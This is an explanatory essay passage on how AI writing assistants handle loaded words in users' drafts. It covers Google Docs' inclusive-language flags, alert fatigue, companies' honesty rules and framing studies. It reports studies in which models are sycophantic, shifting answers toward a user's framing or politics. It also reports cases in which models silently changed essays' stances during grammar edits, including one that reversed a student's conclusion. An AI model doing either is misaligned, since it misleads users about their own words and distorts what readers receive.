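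A word that passes a test for neutrality now may fail it in a few years, or in another language. The official American term for people in the country illegally changed twice in four years. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 language models, found that their political neutrality changed with the language of the prompt, so a Spanish word needs its own test even if its English equivalent has passed.

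The replacement also has to keep the writer's meaning, so "landlord" can't replace "slumlord" even though both sides accept it. Raters could compare the sentence before and after the change and judge whether it still makes the same accusation, much as Feroz and Kunst's raters did with headlines. If no word both keeps the meaning and is acceptable to both sides, the writer can describe the events, as the Associated Press does with attacks. A tenant could say "Our landlord has kept our deposits and left the heating broken since October", but the assistant can only write that if the tenant has given it those details.

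## The case for keeping the word and raising a flag

If the assistant keeps the word and flags it, the tenant learns about the risks that worry defenders of neutral wording and still decides what the letter says, as defenders of deference want.

The writer and the assistant usually know different things. The tenant knows what the landlord said about the deposits, and whether the letter is a last attempt at a settlement or the start of a campaign. The assistant may know that "stole" accuses someone of a crime, that "coloured people" will offend readers, or that the council can check "evictions doubled" against court records. By flagging a word, the assistant can share what it knows without guessing the rest. If it silently changes "stole" to "has not returned", it has to guess that the tenant can't prove dishonesty.

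A needless flag also does less harm than a needless replacement. If the tenant has an email in which the landlord admits inventing the damage, replacing the word removes a justified accusation, while flagging it only takes up a few seconds of the tenant's time.

All this assumes that the flags are mostly right and that people read them. Google tested both assumptions in public in 2022.

### Google Docs' inclusive-language suggestions

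On 31 March 2022, Google (2022) announced five kinds of writing suggestions for Google Docs. Three covered word choice, active voice and conciseness. "Inclusive language" suggestions offered alternatives to potentially discriminatory words, and "word warnings" asked writers to reconsider potentially inappropriate ones. Docs underlined flagged words in purple as the writer typed. Clicking the underline showed a short description of the suggestion, which the writer could accept or reject. The suggestions went to business and education customers and were on by default, but users could turn them off.

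So the word stayed unless the writer changed it, as it should with a flag. The problem was which words Docs flagged. One journalist got a warning on "landlord", with "property owner" or "proprietor" suggested instead, according to Vice's *Google's AI-Powered 'Inclusive Warnings' Feature Is Very Broken* (2022). When an editor at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, typed the site's name, Docs showed a warning that some of her words "may not be inclusive to all readers" and that she should consider different ones.

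Vice's journalists then pasted in famous texts. Docs suggested changing John F. Kennedy's "for all mankind" to "for all humankind", and "policemen" to "police officers" in the *SCUM Manifesto*, a radical feminist tract. It also suggested "intense" instead of "fierce" in Martin Luther King's "the fierce urgency of now", though that looks more like a suggestion about style than inclusiveness. It flagged nothing in an interview in which David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, used a racial slur and talked about hunting Black people.

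The journalists were looking for embarrassing examples, so these tests don't show how often Docs got it wrong. But they suggest that it responded to single words, largely regardless of what the text meant. Google told Vice that its models learn from millions of common phrases and so can reflect human biases. It added that it didn't have a complete solution and might never have one.

Sky News' *Google Docs criticised for 'woke' inclusive language suggestions* (2022) quotes the director of the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch calling the feature "speech-policing". Vice complained that replacing "landlord" with "property owner" flatters landlords, much as "person of means" flatters a billionaire. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education, told The Washington Times (2022) that he had no problem with suggestions and that the problem would be institutions requiring them. He is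 right that a suggestion isn't censorship, but a warning that a word may exclude people still implies that the writer has done something wrong, and Docs didn't specify who would feel excluded by "landlord".

By 25 April Google had paused the inclusive-language suggestions, telling The Washington Times that it was examining concerns that they could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". On 20 May it paused the rollout of the whole set of suggestions, except for people already testing it. The announcement has not been updated since.

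Google's next writing tool for Docs was Proofread. Google (2023) listed suggestions for conciseness, active voice, wording and splitting long sentences. Writers could open the suggestions in a sidebar when they were ready and filter them by type. Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026) gives a similar list. Neither list mentions inclusive language. Google's Gemini assistant can also edit a document in Docs, showing its edits as tracked changes for the writer to approve, according to TechRepublic's *10 Gemini Tricks to Try in Google Docs*.

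### What comparable tools do

Microsoft Word has kept its inclusiveness checks. Ithaca College's *How to Use the Inclusive Language Check in Microsoft Office* tells staff and students how to turn them on and lists categories such as age bias, ethnic slurs, gender-specific language and socioeconomic bias. Gizmodo complained that Microsoft had hidden the checks in the settings when it should have made them the default. But one advantage of hiding them is that most people who see the flags have asked for them and are probably more willing to act on them.

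Word also skips these checks inside double quotation marks, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Word 'Woke' Settings Explained*. A tenant who quotes a neighbour's insult therefore gets no warning about it. The rule is crude, but it avoids the mistake GPT-4 made with the reported word "hypocrite".

Other tools let writers refuse a suggestion permanently. ProWritingAid's "Ignore" button dismisses a suggestion once, while its "Disable Rule" button turns off the rule in all documents. Grammarly can hide some kinds of suggestion, such as those about the Oxford comma, and it saves instructions that users write in their own words. A campaigner could tell it once to leave "pro-life" alone, and an abortion clinic could do the same with "pro-choice".

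### What separates a flag from a lecture

To flag a word usefully, an assistant has to name a consequence for this writer and this reader. A tenant can weigh the warning "'Stole' accuses your landlord of a crime, and he may threaten to sue", whereas "'Slumlord' is an unfair way to describe a property owner" only gives the assistant's opinion. Flags about the law or about checkable figures are also more reliable than flags about readers' feelings, which Feroz and Kunst found that language models can misjudge.

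The flag should be short and leave the decision to the writer. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied for a week how 16 people used an editor in which AI helpers volunteered advice. The writers often ignored the advice to avoid losing their flow. They found it less intrusive when it took up little visual space and didn't tell them what to do. The study was small and the advice was mostly about ideas, but the finding plausibly applies to single words too. For example, "Do you have the court figures for 'doubled'?" is less intrusive than "Cite a source for this claim."

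A flag that comes with a ready-made replacement can pressure the user to accept it. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with automatic suggestions, said that suggestions were "more like a default". Warnings did not protect writers from biased suggestions in another study, so they are not a reliable solution. The assistant can reduce the pressure by describing the risk first and offering new wording only if the tenant wants it.

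An assistant should also accept a user's decision to keep a word. If the tenant has read the flag on "stole" and the word is still there in the next draft, flagging it again would be nagging.

The same standard has to apply to both sides. A landlord who writes "the tenants stole the cooker" should get the same flag as a tenant who makes a similar accusation, and "arrears doubled" needs a source as much as "evictions doubled" does. The number of flags can still differ, because someone who accuses three people of crimes in a letter should get more flags than someone who accuses nobody, whichever side they are on.

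### How often people ignore alerts

Much of the research on how people respond to flags comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about drug interactions and reminds them about vaccines and tests. Doctors who see too many of these warnings start to dismiss them, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor has information the software lacks. The rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3% to over 90% across studies, so a high override rate alone doesn't show whether people are ignoring good advice or bad.

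*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to find out what makes people stop responding. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance fell a further 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders didn't fade with time. The study didn't vary the reminders experimentally, so other differences between clinicians may explain part of this. The results suggest that a writing assistant should worry more about showing too many flags or repeating them than about flags losing their effect as the novelty fades.

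A Twitter experiment is closer to the tenant's situation. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) enrolled 219,052 users who were about to post a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive. Half saw a prompt that showed them their reply and asked whether they wanted to review it. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 sampled revisions, only 37 were less offensive, while others hid a swear word behind asterisks or made no real change. The researchers estimated that about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply. The more often users saw the prompt, the more likely they were to send their reply unchanged.

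Users who got the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive replies without posting fewer replies overall. But it interrupted people in the middle of an argument, and a tenant who has asked for a proofread is probably more open to comments.

Flags can also make people less careful about whatever isn't flagged. *Interpretive Proactivity* (2026) cites research in which a system marked the guesses it was unsure of. Users caught more of the marked mistakes but fewer of the unmarked ones, and the net gain could be close to zero. A tenant who sees a flag on "stole" may assume the assistant has checked "doubled" and found it correct. The assistant could say what it didn't check, but that would make the note longer.

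### A threshold for flags

These costs suggest a simple rule. Flag a word when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the writer would change the word if told about the problem, *L* is the value of that change to the writer, and *c* is the burden of the interruption. *L* and *c* can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.4 chance the tenant would change "stole" after learning of the legal risk, that avoiding the risk is worth 50, and that the burden of reading the flag is 2. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is well above 2, so the assistant should flag the word. The tenant almost certainly chose "handout" on purpose, so the chance of a change might be 0.02, and the change might be worth 10. The expected benefit is then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which is below 2, so the assistant should say nothing. For the same reason,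 it should not flag the landlord's "handout to people who won't pay".

The rule is a special case of one in Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz designed LookOut, a program that guessed from a user's email whether they wanted to schedule a meeting. He argued that software should act unasked only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of doing nothing. A flag that changes the writer's mind gains *L* − *c*, and one that doesn't loses *c*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *p*(*L* − *c*) = (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *p* = *c*/*L*. For "stole" that is 2/50, or 0.04, so the flag would be worth raising even if the estimate of 0.4 were several times too high. For "handout" it is 0.2, so more than one writer in five would have to change the word for the flag to be worth raising.

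LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar when it was high. An assistant shouldn't copy the last step when it proofreads, because users can easily miss a changed word in a letter, whereas an opened calendar is easy to notice and undo.

The rule also explains why an assistant shouldn't repeat a flag. Once the tenant has refused to change "stole", *p* might fall to 0.01, and 0.01 × 50 is only 0.5. Flagging more words raises *c* instead. Suppose a flag on "slumlord" would be worth 4 on its own, but would make the tenant 30% less likely to act on the flag about "stole". That loses 30% of 20, or 6, which raises *c* from 2 to 8 for the second flag, so the assistant should leave it out.

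Real values for *p* and *c* should come from what writers do, because people are poor judges of when they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help with. The participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take.

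Writers' behaviour can also mislead, since some will change a word only because a machine questioned it. That raises *p* without improving the letter. If people on one side of a dispute do this more often, a system that learned *p* separately for each side's words would flag that side more. Developers can prevent this by using the same *p* for both texts in a mirrored pair, meaning two texts that match in form and strength but take opposite sides.

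The rule covers only harm to the writer. If someone deliberately fills a leaflet with slurs, *p* is near zero, so under the formula the assistant should say nothing. It needs a separate rule for whether to help with such a leaflet.

### Where the three views part

People who would keep, flag or replace the tenant's words could all accept this formula and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about what words and edits do.

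One disagreement is over whether a value-laden word also states a fact. If "slumlord" does, replacing it loses information, and the assistant can reasonably flag it and ask for evidence. If the word only expresses anger, there is no factual claim to check.

They also disagree about whether an assistant can edit a draft without changing the stance it expresses. Replacing a word is easier to defend if that is possible. Otherwise, keeping "slumlord" isn't enough to defer to the user, because edits to the surrounding sentences could still weaken the complaint, and a flag on one word wouldn't reveal that.

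The case for flags assumes that the tenant can read "has not returned", reject it and still believe the landlord is a thief. But if seeing the milder phrase makes the tenant less sure, even an optional suggestion has some of the influence that critics of replacement object to.

The last dispute is over whether the effects add up across writers. One softened letter hardly matters to anyone but the tenant and the landlord. But if thousands of tenants use the same assistant and most accept its advice, the council may get many similar, milder letters, even though every writer was free to refuse.

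## When a value-laden word also states a fact

It is easier to justify deferring to a user's opinions than to their factual claims. A tenant is entitled to any opinion of the landlord, but court records show whether evictions doubled. Many value-laden words express both an opinion and a factual claim, so an assistant that leaves "stole" in a tenant's letter out of respect for the tenant's opinion may also leave in a false accusation.

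Accuracy can also be a reason to keep a strong word, as it is for "stole" if the landlord has admitted inventing the damage.

### A test for factual content

To find the factual part of a word, an assistant can ask what new information would lead the writer to withdraw it. If someone could agree with the writer on all the relevant facts and still object to the word, they would be objecting to the attitude it adds.

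| Word | What must be true for it to apply | Attitude it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "stole" | The landlord dishonestly kept money that belonged to the tenants | Condemnation, which few people would withhold if the facts were true |
| "slumlord" | He lets out housing in bad repair and is to blame for its condition | Contempt for him as a landlord |
| "genocide" | Someone killed or seriously harmed members of a group, intending to destroy the group at least in part | The gravest condemnation |
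| "illegal alien" | The person is not an American and has no legal right to be in the United States | Disapproval of the person as well as of the breach of the law |
| "doubled" | The later figure is about twice the earlier one | None |

"Stole" is mostly factual, since the tenant would have to withdraw it if the landlord were shown to have acted honestly, even if the tenant were still angry. "Slumlord" is more of a mix of fact and judgment. An inspector's report that the flat is in good repair would refute it, but two people who have read the same report of serious disrepair can still disagree about whether to use the word.

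The table's conditions for "genocide" follow the 1948 United Nations convention, which requires "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Mass killing without that intent can be a crime against humanity, but it isn't genocide under the convention. A writer who accuses Israel of genocide in Gaza and one who accuses Hamas of genocide on 7 October 2023 are both making claims about intent, which a death toll alone can't settle.

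It is false to call anyone with a valid visa an "illegal alien". The term can also mislead when someone is in the country unlawfully, because some readers will take "illegal" to mean "criminal". Crossing the American border without permission is a crime, but overstaying a visa is usually only a civil violation. "Undocumented immigrant" can mislead in a similar way, since someone who overstayed a visa may have a passport and many other documents.

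"Doubled" is the easiest to check if the tenant says what doubled. It could refer to landlords' court claims, eviction orders or bailiff visits, which are different figures. The starting year matters too. Suppose a town had 100 evictions in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Evictions doubled from 2024 to 2025 but were no higher than in 2023, so the tenant and the council will prefer different starting years.

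### Where the test fails

The test depends on people agreeing about what must be true for a word to apply. They often disagree, partly because many words have both an everyday and a legal sense. The tenant may say "stole" and mean only that the landlord had no right to the money.

Courts consider whether readers would take a word literally. In *Greenbelt Cooperative Publishing Association v. Bresler* (1970), a property developer sued a local newspaper in Maryland for reporting that residents had called his negotiating position "blackmail". The US Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper because even a careless reader would have understood the word as exaggeration, not as an accusation of a crime. The tenant's "stole our deposits" is riskier because the landlord could actually have stolen the deposits, so a reader may well take the phrase literally.

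Thick terms cause a different problem, because some of the conditions for applying them are themselves judgements. "Slumlord" requires that the landlord is to blame, which an inspection of the building can't establish. One person thinks a landlord who can't afford repairs should sell the building, while another thinks he is doing his best. They disagree about whether the word applies, even though they agree on every fact an assistant could look up. McDowell's argument about "chaste" would lead one to expect such disagreements.

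Sometimes the dispute is over the definition. The genocide convention doesn't protect political groups or social classes. When a UN-backed court tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, the genocide charges covered the Vietnamese and Cham minorities but not the much larger number of ethnic Khmer who died. Many people still call the whole catastrophe the Cambodian genocide. An assistant that corrected the word "genocide" in a survivor's memoir would be enforcing a treaty definition that the survivor never agreed to use.

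The test also applies to one word at a time, so it misses what sentences imply together. The tenant's letter mentions the increase in evictions straight after calling the reform a handout, which suggests that the reform caused the increase. That suggestion could be false even if every word passes the test.

An assistant can avoid some of these problems by checking only the conditions that both sides of a dispute accept. Everyone agrees that a slumlord lets out housing in bad repair, so if the tenant's own notes describe a flat in good repair, the assistant should raise the factual problem. If the flat is damp and the only question is who deserves the blame, the assistant can leave the choice of word to the tenant. The dispute has to exist outside the letter, however, so a tenant can't make "doubled" a matter of opinion by saying that to them it means "went up a lot".

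People agree on very little about when some words apply. Those who argue over whether offensive speech is "violence", for example, may agree only that violence is bad, which leaves the assistant nothing to check.

### Who asserts a ghostwritten sentence

The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the person who chooses the words from the "principal", whose position the words express. They are usually the same person, but when a politician delivers a speechwriter's line "I will cut taxes", the politician makes the promise. Likewise, the tenant who signs the letter accuses the landlord of theft, even if an assistant wrote every word.

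Lawyers work under a similar division. The American Bar Association's model rules say that representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's political or moral views. At trial, a lawyer may argue that the landlord is a thief but may not offer a personal opinion on whether the client's cause is just. A lawyer also may not offer evidence they know to be false.

But the tenant reads the draft before the council does. If the tenant noted only that "evictions are up" and the assistant writes "evictions doubled", the tenant will reasonably assume the assistant found the figure somewhere. The assistant has in effect told the tenant that evictions doubled, although the sentence is in the tenant's voice. Honesty towards the user therefore covers any fact the assistant adds to a draft. A fact the tenant supplied is different, because the tenant isn't relying on the assistant for it.

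### What the companies' honesty rules cover

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Claude should not tell even white lies in its own voice, but arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Whether Claude should help someone else deceive people therefore depends mainly on the harm it could cause.

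The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, set a slightly different rule. By default, it prohibited models from misleading users, developers or third parties, including by withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding. The council is a third party, so on its face the rule covered the tenant's letter.

The rule made an exception for text that nobody reasonably expects to be true, such as invented government statistics for a satirical article, but a council does expect the figures in a complaint to be true. Opinions were less of a problem, because OpenAI also told models to generally argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked. One example was an argument for limiting a city's buildings to three storeys. A model could therefore write "the reform is a handout" for the tenant and "the protections are a handout" for the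 landlord.

A separate rule covered text the user had already written. Models were to translate it, summarise it or correct its grammar even if they would normally refuse to write such material, as long as they added no more of it. OpenAI reasoned that helping does little extra harm when the user already has the text and an ordinary spellchecker could do the same job. The rule was about sensitive content, but its reasoning partly applies to false statements too. Correcting the spelling of "stole" adds little to an accusation the tenant has already made, but finding more crimes to accuse the landlord of would add a great deal.

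An odd gap in the 2025 rules let a user or developer override the ban on lying with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's example was a developer telling a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on. OpenAI warned that misleading others with a model's output might break its usage policies, but it didn't want the model to "police the truth" of developers' requests. If a tenant had openly asked for a false eviction figure, the honesty rule alone would not have stopped the model from supplying it.

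OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on 18 August 2026 the company updated the document to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", but they give no further detail. The two kinds of premise call for different responses in a letter. If the court records show that evictions fell, "doubled" is false, and the assistant should tell the tenant. If the tenant hasn't given a source, the figure is unsupported but may still be right. The assistant can ask where it came from, but has no grounds for deleting it.

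OpenAI kept honesty as one of the five values in its October 2026 rewrite of the Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That wording fits the assistant's own statements better than it fits a user's letter. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

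### Where help with someone else's claim should end

The tenant was there and may have good grounds for saying that the landlord stole something, but an assistant that has seen only the letter has none. An assistant that wrote only what it could assert itself couldn't help anyone complain about an event it hadn't witnessed, or help the landlord reply. The council also knows that a complaint gives one side of the story, and it can ask for the other.

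This defence covers claims that the assistant can't verify, but not claims that it has good reason to think are false. Suppose the tenant mentions that the landlord returned the deposits in March but wants the letter to say he stole them, to get the council's attention. That would be a false statement of fact to a third party that damages the landlord's reputation, which is roughly the legal definition of defamation. The assistant should decline to write or polish that sentence, but it can still help with the complaint about the heating. It should also decline to help a landlord tell a letting agency that a tenant with a perfect record never paid the rent.

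Inventing evidence is worse than making a false accusation, because readers discount accusations but tend to trust documents. An assistant should not write a backdated log of repair requests for the tenant, or a report for the landlord of an inspection that never happened. This holds even if the complaint is true. A tenant who phoned about the boiler six times can say so in the letter, but backdating a log to last winter deceives the council about what the tenant wrote down at the time.

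A text can also deceive readers about who is speaking. If the assistant writes ten letters from ten invented neighbours, the council will think that ten households have complained, even if every sentence about the building is accurate. Ten real neighbours who ask for help with their own letters do not mislead the council in this way, even if all of them write "slumlord".

### When a model answers in the user's terms

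Users also put value-laden words in their questions, and those words can change the answers. The fullest evidence comes from *Framing the Narrative*, which tested ten language models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

The researchers wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in different terms, so one version might say "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants". An AI model suggested the pairs of terms, and the researchers reviewed them. They asked each model every question five times, both as multiple choice and as an open question. Three of the ten models also scored the open answers.

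Every answer was scored on a five-point scale, with higher numbers closer to the side that the researchers had designated as "pro". They then subtracted the average score under the "anti" side's terms from the average under the "pro" side's terms. A difference of 1 is a quarter of the scale's range. If the words had no effect, the result would be close to 0.

They also tested loaded premises, which are assumptions built into a question. One version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, while another might mention economic growth. The table gives the smallest and largest difference among the models in each group.

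| Models and change to the question | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models, contested terms | 0.51 to 1.55 | 0.27 to 0.92 |
| Seven open-weight models, loaded premises | 0.37 to 1.26 | 1.02 to 2.21 |
| Three closed models, contested terms | 0.16 to 1.01 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Three closed models, loaded premises | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 1.79 |

All ten models moved in both formats towards the side the wording signalled. Premises had a larger effect than terms overall. Across the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), the average difference was 1.22 points for premises and 0.88 for terms.

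Swapping the terms reversed which side the open-weight models supported in 24% of the multiple-choice pairs and about 10% of the open-text pairs. The open-text figure is uncertain because it ranged from about 8% to 21% depending on which model did the scoring. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in about 21% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Such a large gap between models released around the same time suggests that companies can reduce the problem, though it's unclear from the study how.

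The effect of terms also varied by topic. It was largest for the war in Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28). Perhaps models were trained on so many arguments about "illegal" and "undocumented" that the choice between them no longer affects the answer much, but the researchers didn't test this.

The researchers warn that the paired terms don't always mean exactly the same thing. A change of answer can be reasonable when the new term changes the facts in the question. "Should slumlords pay higher fines?" concerns only landlords with bad housing, so a model can consistently answer yes to it and no to "Should landlords pay higher fines?" The test for factual content helps identify when a change isn't reasonable. If two terms have the same factual conditions, as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants" nearly do, a different answer is hard to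 justify. The premise results are harder to interpret, because the opposing premises were separate statements and a model may have agreed with both.

The study was also limited to single questions in English, so it can't show what happens over a long conversation. It didn't measure whether the answers affected anyone's opinions, and it can't show which stage of training caused the shifts. The closed models included Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, which are among their companies' smaller models, and larger ones may behave differently.

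### From deference to sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Framing the Narrative* also tested a more familiar form of it by telling models the user's politics. Answers to the same questions differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points depending on whether the user was liberal or conservative. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. A contested term such as "death tax" also hints at the user's politics, though less directly. Models may be responding to that hint, but the study doesn't establish this.

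*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) comes closer to isolating the problem. It tested six models with questions that presupposed a view without giving evidence or argument for it. The presuppositions conveyed only how confident the user was, but the models still shifted towards the user's view.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic may not work. In the same study, that instruction made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and disagreed with users more often than they had without it. An assistant that overcorrected might respond to "slumlord" by defending the landlord, which would be no more objective than joining in the criticism.

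The assistant can still keep the word in the tenant's letter, where it expresses the tenant's judgement, but it should not adopt that judgement as its own. If the tenant asks, "Can our slumlord keep the deposits?", it should explain when landlords may make deductions and what evidence they need. It should give the same explanation to a landlord who asks, "Can I keep the deposit of these freeloaders?" The October 2025 Model Spec included a rule that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. The assistant can write "your landlord" in the first reply and "your tenants" in the second, without scolding either person for their choice of word.

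An assistant can repeat a user's term without being sycophantic. If a campaigner asks which "pro-life" groups are active in Ohio, repeating the phrase may just identify the groups. Repeating a term is sycophantic when it expresses a conclusion the assistant would not otherwise have reached. An example is a tenant who calls their landlord a "slumlord" and asks for an assessment of their dispute, and an assistant that replies, "the slumlord has no defence".

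The assistant should not avoid a strong word that is accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists endorsing a user's framing as a form of sycophancy, but it also lists hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If a court has convicted the landlord of theft, the assistant can say that he stole the money. The paper also lists deferring to the user's judgement when the assistant should engage critically. If a tenant asks whether "stole" is safe to send, the assistant should discuss the evidence rather than reply, "It's your letter."

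The two roles are easiest to confuse when they occur in one conversation. A tenant whose letter the assistant has just proofread may ask, "So will we win?" The assistant has helped to finish sentences containing "slumlord", "stole" and "doubled", but correcting the letter gave it no new evidence that the letter is true. It should base its answer on the tenancy agreement, the photographs and the landlord's emails.

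## Whether assistants can edit a draft without moving its stance

If a tenant writes "Our slumlord stole our deposits" and the assistant changes it to "We feel that our slumlord may have stolen our deposits", the edit keeps the insult but turns the accusation into a suspicion.

To measure such changes, researchers can score a text's stance on a proposal from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Stance drift is the score after an edit minus the score before it. Suppose a tenant and a landlord each write a letter about stricter rules for landlords, and the letters score 0.9 and 0.1. If an assistant's edits change the scores to 0.8 and 0.2, it has compressed them, moving both opinions towards the middle. Scores of 0.95 and 0.15 would instead show a directional bias, because both letters moved towards the same side.

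### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had the model write less than 40% of the text, and the other 27 as heavy users.

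GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so a 30% share, for example, would rise to about 51%. The light users' essays were much like the control group's in content.

The comparison has a serious weakness because participants chose how much to use the model, even though access to it was assigned at random. People with no firm view about money may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users.

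The researchers conclude that the model-written essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. But their pre-task questionnaire covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not money, so they had no earlier opinion to compare with each essay. Some heavy users also asked for balance. One told the model to argue that people need money for basic needs but money alone can't bring true happiness, and the researchers present the result as an example of a neutral essay. The model may still have influenced that thesis, because it had suggested something similar when the user first asked for ideas.

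A model also classified the essays' stance, and it may have mislabeled formal essays with many concessions as neutral. Despite these problems, companies that rely on user ratings should worry that heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied as people who had written unaided.

### Revising essays that people had already written

The second part of the study is closer to the tenant's case, because someone who asks for a proofread has already decided what to say. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

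The models sometimes changed a conclusion even when asked to revise for grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also deleted "perhaps", so the student now rejects the cars more firmly while giving a reason to support them.

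GPT-5 mini's changes were subtler. A sceptical student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". In its grammar edit, the model wrote that they "are likely to be" a hindrance "in the near term". An enthusiastic student hoped that traffic incidents "could eventually cease", and the model wrote that the cars could "substantially reduce" crashes. Both conclusions became milder, which is consistent with compression. But the model also added an opening claim to the sceptic's essay that the risks and costs outweigh the benefits, which strengthens that essay's stance.

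Abdulhai and colleagues see a general move towards supporting self-driving cars in the models' revisions of students' essays. Their main evidence is that the revisions all moved in a similar direction in an embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together. This shows that the models changed the essays in similar ways, but not that they changed the opinions the students had expressed, because new examples and more formal vocabulary can also move a text in that space.

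The expert comments are another reason for caution, because a model given both advice on improving an argument and an instruction to revise for grammar may follow the advice. The enthusiastic student's own revision added fears about malfunctions, perhaps because the expert had asked for objections, and GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added similar fears. The models' grammar edits moved the essays much less without the comments. On one measure, the average shift fell from 0.042 with the comments to 0.013 without them for GPT-5 mini, and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini.

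A tenant who pastes in a letter and asks only for grammar corrections is in the first situation, so the risk for that request is probably lower than the main finding suggests. The study provides less evidence about light edits in general, because its "minimal" instruction was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows the models to change every sentence.

The models added emotional language to the essays and made them sound more analytical. During general revisions, they increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students usually changed the amount of emotional language by less than 5%. An assistant could therefore remove "slumlord" from the tenant's letter but add other emotional language, such as "deeply troubling".

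### Social media posts on contested topics

The second study, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), measured stance directly. It tested nine models on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. Eight of the models were open-weight, from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

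For six of the topics, the models edited posts that people had written on Twitter, with instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The user's request was to improve the post, polish it or make it more engaging, and each model produced five versions for each request. In a separate task, the models turned short arguments into posts.

The researchers scored each text's stance using five classifiers per topic. Each classifier converts the text into an embedding and compares it with the average for human texts in favour and the average for human texts against. The closer the text is to the first average, the closer its score is to 1. The final score is an average of the five, weighted towards the more accurate classifiers. This method classified about 87% of the human-written Twitter posts correctly, ranging from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

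If *x* is the score of the original post and *y* the score of the edited one, the drift is β = *y* − *x*. The researchers analysed it with a mixed-effects model:

β ~ 1 + original stance + (1 | text) + (1 | prompt)

The first term, 1, stands for the average drift, the estimate of directional bias. The second lets the drift differ between posts for and against. The last two account for some posts and some prompts leading to more drift than others. Without them, the analysis would treat 15 versions of one post as 15 independent pieces of evidence.

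Most models drifted in similar directions, tending to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*). The researchers found no statistically significant bias for a few combinations of model and topic.

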